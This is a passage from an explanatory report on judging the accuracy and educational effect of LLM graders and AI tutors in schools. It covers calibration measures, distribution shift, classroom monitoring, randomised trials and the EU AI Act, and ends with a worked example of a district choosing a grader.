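Distance can also identify individual answers that are unlike the rest. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on whether such answers are harder to grade. They had 17 open-weight models label answers from SciEntsBank and from Beetle, a collection of answers about electricity and electronics from the same 2013 competition. They then estimated how hard each answer was to grade using item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model.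 They treated each LLM as a test-taker and each student answer as a test question. An extra term in the Rasch formula allowed for an LLM being better or worse than usual at grading the answers to a particular question.

Cong and colleagues measured how isolated each answer was by its average distance from the five most similar answers in the same collection. The correlation between isolation and difficulty was 0.21 in both collections, so isolation accounts for about 4% of the variation in difficulty. A teacher who checked the most isolated answers would find only somewhat more grading errors than one who checked at random. Difficulty correlated most strongly (−0.30 and −0.26) with a language model's estimate of how likely the student's answer was to follow from the reference answer. An answer's length had almost no relation to its difficulty.

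### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 80%. If a grader were well calibrated in the classroom, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method that does not need such exact calibration, called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

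1. Run the grader on marked benchmark answers and calculate its error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold t for which the share of benchmark answers below t equals that error rate.
3. Run the grader on unmarked classroom answers. The share below t is the estimated error rate in the classroom.

For example, if the grader is wrong on 15% of benchmark answers, and its confidence is below 0.82 on 15% of all benchmark answers, then t is 0.82. If its confidence is below 0.82 on 27% of classroom answers, its estimated accuracy in the classroom is 73%.

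In tests on image and language datasets, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But ATC can detect a shift only if it lowers the model's confidence. If a grader misreads invented spelling and remains just as confident, the estimate stays at 85% however many marks are wrong. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration gets worse under a shift even when the model keeps some of its accuracy, and that confidence-based estimates of accuracy get worse under natural shifts.

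### How well graders know when they are wrong

Two studies measured the calibration of LLM graders. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on long chemistry answers and on short answers from SciEntsBank and Beetle. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, gpt-oss-20b, on 4,562 SciEntsBank answers from subjects the competition had held back.

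Both studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by its band's share of the answers. If 600 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and 400 have a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.70, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

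| Source of the confidence score | ECE, uncorrected (Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues) | ECE, after correction (Cong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The model states its confidence | 0.166 | 0.051 |
| Probability the model gives to its verdict | 0.235 | 0.096 |
| Share of repeated gradings with the same verdict | 0.229 | 0.029 |

Cong and colleagues' figures are lower at least partly because they used marked answers to correct the confidence scores. They set aside 10% of the answers, about 456, to learn how each kind of score related to the right marks, and tested the corrected scores on the rest. Asking the model for its confidence gave the best uncorrected scores, but after correction repeated grading had the lowest ECE. The studies also used different models and answers, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

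Repeated grading can assign high confidence to wrong verdicts. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had each model grade every answer five times, and all five verdicts agreed in 89.5% of cases. The models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time, so at least one in eight of these unanimous verdicts must have been wrong. Only about 10% of the answers had a confidence below 1, so no ATC threshold could match an error rate of 25%.

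Good calibration is also not enough to pick out the wrong marks. A grader that was 75% confident in every verdict and right 75% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help a teacher choose which marks to check. AUROC is the important measure for this purpose. Here it is the probability that a random correct verdict has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged only 0.668, where 0.5 is chance.

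Cong and colleagues got better results by combining the three kinds of confidence with a measure of how ambiguous an answer was. They grouped answers with similar embeddings and checked whether the human markers had given the answers in each group the same mark. Accuracy was 70.4% on all the answers and about 90% when they left out the 40% with the lowest combined confidence. However, they drew the 456 marked answers at random from the same collection as the test answers, and the two sets probably covered many of the same questions. The result therefore shows what a school could achieve after marking some of its own answers, but not whether the method would work on new questions for which no answers had been marked.

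The best measure of uncertainty may also depend on the question. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared 14 measures by having 14 models grade each answer five times, using answers to 14 questions or question sets. Measures based only on how often each mark appeared did better on average than those that compared the models' written reasons. The best on average was entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the five gradings that gave a particular mark. But the ranking of the measures varied more between questions than between models or prompts.

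### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Another approach is to have two graders mark the same classroom answers and count how often they agree. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites a similar method from 2004, co-validation, which used disagreement on unlabelled data to validate classifiers.

If each answer is either right or wrong, both graders have accuracy p, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share

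a = p² + (1 − p)²

of the answers. Assuming the graders are better than chance, this gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Two graders that agree on 82% of answers would each be 90% accurate.

The estimate is too high if the graders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each grader is wrong on 25% of answers and both are wrong on 16%. They disagree on the 9% where only the first is wrong and the 9% where only the second is wrong, so they agree on 82%. The formula puts their accuracy at 90%, but it is 75%.

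Hardy and Kim found signs of such shared errors when LLMs rated lessons, and Cong and colleagues' study of difficulty suggests that short-answer graders make them too. On the hardest fifth of the SciEntsBank answers, the five models with detailed results were right between 2.1% and 16.6% of the time. These figures are low partly because an answer counts as hard when most of the models get it wrong. The kind of error is more informative. As the answers got harder, the models increasingly labeled answers "partially correct" when they deserved one of the other four labels. Two graders that default to this middle label when the evidence is unclear will agree on many wrong marks.

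Disagreement between graders is more useful than agreement because it sets a minimum for their average error rate. If two graders disagree on 18% of answers, their average error rate is at least 9%, whether or not their errors are correlated. A rise in disagreement from one month to the next is therefore a good reason to mark some answers by hand.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model under test, and adds a second, more general model for guidance. This should help if the two models make different mistakes, which a school cannot assume when it uses one leading LLM to check another.

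### What unlabelled data cannot show

The table shows how the methods might respond to three changes in a class. All the numbers are invented, and the grader keeps its original rubric throughout.

| Change | Accuracy of domain classifier | Grader's accuracy, estimated from confidence | Agreement with a second grader | Grader's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
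| Students now type in capital letters | 99% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Younger students join, with invented spelling | 92% | 79% | 84% | 68% |
| School stops giving credit for answers without working | 50% | 85% | 90% | 62% |

The capital letters are a large but benign covariate shift. The younger students' spelling is a harmful one. Every method detects it, but the estimate based on confidence misses most of the damage. The new marking policy is a concept shift. The students write the same answers, so the inputs, the grader's marks, its confidence and its agreement with the second grader do not change, and none of the methods can detect that more marks are now wrong. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis of a similar case where the inputs stay the same but some of the right answers change.

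Garg and colleagues prove that calculating an arbitrary model's accuracy in the classroom requires an assumption that determines p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct answer to input x in that setting. This is true even if we know everything about the benchmark and exactly how often each input occurs in the classroom.

Different assumptions can give different estimates from the same data. The invented grader from earlier recognises 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. It marks 82% of answers as correct on a benchmark where 80% are correct, but only 49.5% in a new class.

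If this is a label shift, the grader still marks 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong answers as correct. It marked 49.5% of the class's answers as correct, so the share that are actually correct, q, satisfies 0.95q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.495. This gives a q of 30% and a grader accuracy of 77.5%.

Suppose instead that the shift is a covariate shift and the grader's verdicts are as trustworthy as before. On the benchmark, its "correct" verdicts were right 92.7% of the time and its "wrong" verdicts 77.8% of the time. The grader's estimated accuracy is then 0.495 × 0.927 + 0.505 × 0.778, or 85%. Its marks fit both explanations equally well. A teacher could usually find out which is right by marking 200 randomly chosen answers, since the standard error would be about 3 percentage points.

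### Letting the model grade only when it is confident

A school can set a confidence threshold, accept the model's marks when its confidence is above that threshold, and pass the other answers to a teacher. Two numbers describe the result: coverage, which is the share of answers that the model grades, and the error rate among those answers.

In their confidence study, Cong and colleagues describe three earlier systems that send answers to a person when the model's confidence is low. This is different from flagging unusual answers. Funayama and others set the confidence threshold on development data to limit the grader's errors. Bexte and others based confidence on the similarity between answers. Zehner and others designed a chain of fine-tuned models and human graders for large-scale assessments.

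The illustration below compares a benchmark with a classroom. Each has 1,000 answers, and the numbers are invented.

| Grader's confidence | Benchmark answers | Wrong marks | Classroom answers | Wrong marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 600 | 24 (4%) | 500 | 75 (15%) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 250 | 35 (14%) | 300 | 84 (28%) |
| Below 0.8 | 150 | 51 (34%) | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 1,000 | 249 (25%) |

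With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the model grades 60% of the benchmark answers with an error rate of 4%. In the classroom, it still grades 50% of the answers, so the teacher has a little more marking than expected and no obvious reason to worry. But 15% of the marks that the teacher never sees are wrong, because the model is now overconfident.

The school could raise the threshold. Suppose 200 of the classroom answers have a confidence of at least 0.97, and the model marks ten of them incorrectly. The error rate is then 5%, but the teacher has to grade the other 800 answers. The school can find this new threshold only by marking some classroom answers.

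Coverage this low is realistic. For GPT-OSS-120B on SciEntsBank, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report coverage of about 20% at a 10% error rate and 11.5% at a 5% error rate. No model exceeded 19.5% coverage at a 5% error rate. When a model stated its confidence or the researchers used the probability of its verdict, 86% of the confidence scores were above 0.8. A threshold that sounds strict, such as 0.8, may therefore let most verdicts through.

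### Monitoring over a school year

For safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, Hodge and colleagues recommend checking throughout a system's life that its design assumptions still hold, and deciding in advance how to respond to an alert. A school can apply both ideas to an AI grader.

For each answer, the school should log the date, class, question, mark and the model's confidence, and whether a teacher changed the mark. It should also log the versions of the rubric, prompt and model, because a change in any of these can alter the marks. The rubric version matters most for detecting a concept shift, since the answers may show no sign of one.

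Each week, the school can calculate the share of answers that receive each mark and the share sent to the teacher. If it uses a domain classifier or embedding distance, it should compare new answers with those from its last marked classroom test. Comparing them with the benchmark would signal a shift every week, because classroom answers will always differ from benchmark answers. Even when the comparison is with the classroom test, a new topic will usually look like a shift.

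The school also needs to check some marks by hand. Each month, a teacher could re-mark 100 answers chosen at random from those the model graded on its own. The teacher should mark each answer before seeing the model's mark, and the answers should cover many questions and classes. Checking only the marks that students dispute would miss most marks that are too generous.

Suppose the last test found an error rate of 4%, and the school will act if the teacher finds nine or more errors among the 100 answers. If the answers are independent, the chances that the school will act are as follows.

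| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in one month |
|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 2% |
| 8% | 41% |
| 15% | 97% |

The check would almost certainly catch the overconfident grader in the earlier example within a month. A rise from 4% to 8% might take several months to show up, so the school should also look at the total over a term. Over ten months, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 17%.

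The school should agree on its responses before the year starts. The limits in this table are suggestions.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New rubric, prompt, model version, year group or way of entering answers | Test the grader on newly marked answers before relying on it |
| Share of answers passed to the teacher changes by more than 10 points | Mark 50 of the most unusual answers by hand |
| Disagreement with a second grader rises clearly | Mark a sample of the disputed answers and a random sample of the others |
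| Nine or more errors in the monthly check | Send all answers to teachers until a new test sets a new threshold |

A single teacher may not have time to re-mark 100 answers a month. Several schools could share the work if they use the same grader, prompt and rubric, but they should record each school's errors separately. A combined error rate of 5% could hide one school with a rate of 15%.

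## Running a classroom trial and deciding what to rely on

Offline tests use answers, recordings and lessons that people produced without the model. Once a school adopts the model, students and teachers respond to it, and its inputs change. Students may notice which words earn marks from an AI grader and put them in every answer. With a chatbot, they may ask for the solution before trying the problem. The effect on learning therefore depends on how people use the model as well as how often it is right.

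In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University describe a study of 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics practice platform. After ChatGPT's release, the unsupervised time older students spent on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell relative to the time they spent on graph problems, which are not. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. Testing ChatGPT's accuracy on those problems would not have revealed either change.

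In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who uses the model, so at the start the groups differ only by chance. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) separates two effects that a trial of an AI tutor can measure: a change in the help students receive and a change in what they learn. A new prompt could easily change the help without changing what students learn.

### Designing the trial

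| Choice | Options | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A person approves each output, or students receive it directly | A supervised trial measures the model and the person together |
| Comparison group | Usual lessons, or another kind of help | A tool may beat a worksheet and still be worse than a tutor |
| Outcome | Work done with the AI, or a test without it | Only the test without it measures what students can do alone |
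| Time | Fixed, or up to the student | With free time, the result also reflects how long students worked |
| Unit of randomisation | Sessions, students or whole classes | Smaller units give more precision but let the groups influence each other |
| Length | One session, or a term or more | A short trial cannot show whether students remember the material or change their habits |

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the comparison group's 56.3% on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later, the difference was 3.9 points.

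These figures come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone who was allowed to use AI with everyone who was not. About 70% of those allowed to use it did. If permission had no effect on the rest, the immediate gain among users was 7.2/0.7, or about 10 points. A school deciding whether to allow a tool needs the 7.2-point figure, since some of its students will also ignore the tool.

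Randomising whole classes stops students from sharing the tool with classmates in the comparison group, but it makes the estimated effect less precise. Suppose a district has 1,000 students in 40 classes of 25, and classmates' scores have a correlation of 0.15. The design effect is 1 + 0.15 × 24, or 4.6, so the 1,000 students give about as much precision as 217 randomised one by one. The 95% margin on the difference between the two groups is then ±0.27 standard deviations (SD), compared with ±0.12 SD if the district could randomise all 1,000 students individually. If a test at the start of the year explains 60% of the variation both between and within classes, adjusting for it reduces the margin for whole classes to ±0.17 SD.

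A real trial had similar uncertainty. For *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and Fab AI enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone and asked teachers in the treatment group to use the Gemini chatbot in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their students scored 0.258 SD higher than the control group, but the reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.49. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers randomised classrooms within each of 12 schools. This removes differences between schools from the comparison, but teachers in the same school can exchange ideas across the two groups.

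### A supervised tutor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a seven-week trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 of the students, this was always a pre-written hint. The other 74 had a chat session, which the platform randomly assigned to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it.

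| Help received | Right on a second try at the same question | Right on at least one question after the help | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best measure of learning, because the next unit covers a new topic. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4, and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was better. That is encouraging, but the trial does not rule out equal performance or a small disadvantage. The outcome was also measured with a single multiple-choice question soon after the session, so it does not show what students remembered months later.

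Randomising sessions let the researchers compare both kinds of tutoring on the same students, which makes a small trial more precise. But the same student might have LearnLM on Monday and a human tutor on Tuesday, so the trial could not measure the effect of using LearnLM for a whole term. Some tutors also said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, the measured difference would be too small.

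The best evidence on the model's own reliability comes from the tutors' edits. They approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. If each conversation had five drafts and the need for larger edits were independent between drafts, tutors would make larger edits in about 74% of conversations. Tutors most often edited a draft to fix its pacing, because LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. Without supervision, LearnLM would have sent all of those drafts unedited, and the trial cannot show how students would have reacted.

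Tutors found five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts. They looked for errors only among the drafts they had edited or replaced, so the count leaves out any in the drafts they approved. The model also had an easier task than an open chatbot, because its prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The same error rate may not hold in a school whose software supplies none of this.

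### A chatbot that helped with practice but not the exam

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested unsupervised chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned about 50 classes to three groups for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. The second had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt containing the solution, common mistakes and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

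The table gives scores out of 100. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score | 95% interval for the exam difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 13.7 higher | 5.4 lower | 9.7 lower to 1.1 lower |
| GPT Tutor | 36.1 higher | 0.4 lower | 2.9 lower to 2.1 higher |

The 5.4-point fall is 17% of the comparison group's score. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots worked very well. A survey would not have revealed the problem either, because the students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

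When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42% of the answers and its arithmetic in 8%. The chatbot might have harmed learning by teaching wrong methods or by letting students copy its answers without thinking.

Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation. Students most often asked GPT Base for the answer. Practice scores were lower on problems where GPT Base made more reasoning errors, but the researchers found no clear sign of a larger loss on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, even though students should have been able to spot the arithmetic errors, and this also suggests that students were copying.

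The evidence does not completely rule out that GPT Base's errors lowered exam scores. The researchers estimated an exam loss of 3.5 points on a problem that GPT Base never got wrong, about two-thirds of the overall loss. The standard error of that estimate is 2.7 points, so the real figure could be close to zero or larger than the overall loss. The results for GPT Tutor cannot settle the question, because its prompt both prevented errors and withheld answers.

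The 51% is GPT-4's result on one school's problems in 2023, and today's leading models would make far fewer mistakes. The exam result reflects how students used the chatbot, so a better model would not necessarily improve it. Students who copy correct answers get higher practice scores but may still not learn how to solve the problems.

Contractor and Reyes found learning gains with an ordinary chatbot, perhaps because their students used it differently. They most often asked it to explain concepts. Students who mainly had it write their essays submitted better work in the first session but did no better on the essays they wrote without AI a week later. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

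### Carrying a result to another school

Walker and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of generative AI in education that could support conclusions about cause and effect, up from 20 in an edition published eight months earlier. Only 32 of the 868 papers added to their collection for the update met that standard. According to Education Week, 10 of the 52 studies involved students or educators in American schools. Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and many of the papers have not been peer reviewed.

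The review finds that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, but neither use has consistent effects. Similar designs can have opposite results. Students who used GPT Tutor, which withheld answers, avoided the loss that followed the use of GPT Base. But in another trial of 199 American college students, those who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better afterwards than those who first received encouragement and hints. In a trial of 6,997 American middle-school students, an AI tutor slowed practice without improving overall results on a later test.

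A trial's result is also subject to distribution shift, because it is an average over particular students, topics and ways of using the tool, and another school may differ on any of them. The usual lessons that the tool is compared against can differ too. If students in Sierra Leone gained 0.258 SD over their usual lessons, students at a school whose lessons already include a lot of individual feedback might gain less, even if they used Gemini in the same way.

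Before relying on someone else's trial, a school can check whether the tool, age group, subject, level of supervision and comparison group match its own plans. Walker and colleagues advise school leaders to evaluate each tool against its intended goal in the setting where they will use it. For a tool that helps teachers write feedback, for example, they suggest measuring how useful the feedback is and how well students do on later work that they complete on their own.

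### Do higher benchmark scores lead to more learning?

No published study appears to have tested whether students learn more from models that rank higher on benchmarks. In *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), the researchers say they still hope to build what would be the first tutoring benchmark based on student outcomes.

The nearest evidence comes from *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines results from many studies. The effects on learning did not differ significantly between versions of ChatGPT, although GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the learning tasks rarely needed the stronger model. But the studies differed in their students, subjects and tests, which could hide a real difference between the models.

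The Turkish trial shows that the same model can have different effects. GPT Base and GPT Tutor both ran on GPT-4, but their practice results were 22 points apart and their estimated exam results 5 points apart. A benchmark score for GPT-4 alone could not have predicted either difference, because it would be the same for both.

A direct test would give classes the same software with different models behind it, but it would have to be very large. Suppose one model raised exam scores by 0.05 SD more than the other. With classes like those in the earlier example, and the same test at the start, researchers would need about 920 classes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

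### Matching reliance to the stakes

Schools have to decide with less evidence than that. They can reasonably ask for more evidence where errors do more harm, and limit the model's role until they have it.

| Use | Harm from errors | Evidence needed first | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking practice work | Small, and easy to correct in the next lesson | Accuracy on new questions, with the school's own kind of input | Marks alone, with regular checks of a sample |
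| Drafting marks or feedback | Depends on what the teacher notices | The same, plus the share of errors that teachers catch | Teacher approves each draft |
| Tutoring | Students may learn wrong methods or practise less | Accuracy on the class's problems, plus a trial with a test without AI | Limited use until the trial is complete |
| Term grades or placement | May last for years | Accuracy close to a teacher's, including for each group of students | Flags papers for a second look, while a teacher decides |
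| Judging teachers from lesson transcripts | May damage a career | Agreement with observers and a positive relation with student learning | None on present evidence |

Requiring a teacher's approval reduces errors only if the teacher checks the work. The Eedi tutors edited or replaced about a quarter of the drafts. By contrast, Walker and colleagues report that in a Turkish trial, the 193 teachers who could use an AI assistant for tasks such as planning lessons mostly generated materials and accepted them with little revision. Their students' average exam scores did not change significantly, but motivation fell, and so did the scores of students whose teachers had previously been less effective. FutureEd's *From the Field* quotes Alp Sungu, who worked on both this trial and the chatbot trial, as saying that teachers were potentially replacing their own work with the AI's instead of improving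 it.

In the European Union, the AI Act will also affect these decisions. Its list of high-risk systems includes those intended to evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions, assess what level of education a person should receive or detect cheating in tests. The list's employment section covers systems that evaluate workers, which would include teachers. Some systems that do not materially influence a decision are exempt.

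The provider of a high-risk system must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and that take account of the setting where people will use it. The system must be appropriately accurate for its purpose, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and by what measure. A school that controls the input data must make sure the data suit that purpose. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list. The Act sets no minimum score, so a school still has to judge whether the stated accuracy is good enough and whether it holds for its own students.

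### A district choosing a grader

Suppose a district wants software to mark short science answers in grades 6 to 8. Grader P scores 94% on a published benchmark and grader Q scores 90%. The benchmark consists of high-school answers marked with a different rubric, so the district runs its own test. All the figures in this example are invented.

Teachers mark 600 answers, ten to each of 60 questions that neither grader has seen. P, which led Q by four points on the benchmark, agrees with the teachers' final marks on 83% of the answers, and Q agrees on 84%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points after allowing for the grouping of answers by question, so the district cannot say which grader is more accurate overall.

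The district had decided in advance to look separately at the 150 answers from students still learning English. P is right on 70% of these and Q on 80%. The standard error is about 4 points, so this difference is probably real, and the district chooses Q.

It then considers whether a teacher could check Q's marks instead of marking from scratch. To find out how many errors teachers catch, it hides 50 wrong marks among 300 drafts. The teachers correct only 20 of the 50 (40%). If Q is wrong on 16% of answers, 9.6% would still have a wrong mark after a teacher's check.

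The district roughly estimates the staff time each option takes per answer. Marking an answer takes one minute and checking a draft takes 0.4 minutes. A wrong mark takes three minutes to sort out on a practice quiz and 30 on a term test. The total for each option is the time spent marking or checking, plus the share of wrong marks multiplied by the time it takes to sort one out.

| Who marks | Time spent | Wrong marks left | Total cost, practice quiz | Total cost, term test |
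|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 1.0 | 5% | 1.15 | 2.50 |
| Q, with a teacher's check | 0.4 | 9.6% | 0.69 | 3.28 |
| Q alone | 0 | 16% | 0.48 | 4.80 |

On these figures, Q should mark practice quizzes on its own and teachers should mark term tests. Checking Q's marks on term tests would be worthwhile only if teachers caught more than about 56% of its errors. The calculation leaves out harm that is hard to express in minutes, such as a child losing confidence after an unfair mark. It also uses an average across students. Students learning English would get more wrong marks than others, so the district might have teachers check those students' quizzes anyway.

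The district still does not know how Q will affect learning. For one term, it has Q mark the practice quizzes in 20 classes chosen at random, while teachers mark the same quizzes in 20 others. All the students then take a test without AI, and the teachers marking it do not know which group each student was in. The classes that used Q score 0.05 SD higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.22. A large loss is therefore unlikely, but the trial has not shown that Q helps.

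The trial can also show whether students have adapted to the grader. At the end of the term, the district runs Q on 600 quiz answers from each group and compares its marks with teachers'. In the comparison classes, whose students never saw Q's marks, Q is still right 84% of the time. In the classes that used Q, it is right only 72% of the time, because some students have learned to list key terms without explaining them. The original test could not have detected this shift, because it resulted from using the grader in class.

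Even with 28% of its marks wrong, using Q alone works out to 0.84 minutes per practice answer, compared with 1.15 for a teacher. But these figures don't include the harm to students if a grader that rewards lists of key terms teaches them to write such lists, as it may. The district could keep Q for practice while it changes the prompt to require an explanation, then test Q again on answers from students who had learned to list key terms. The district has no reason to extend Q to term tests, where students would have even more to gain from learning what it rewards.
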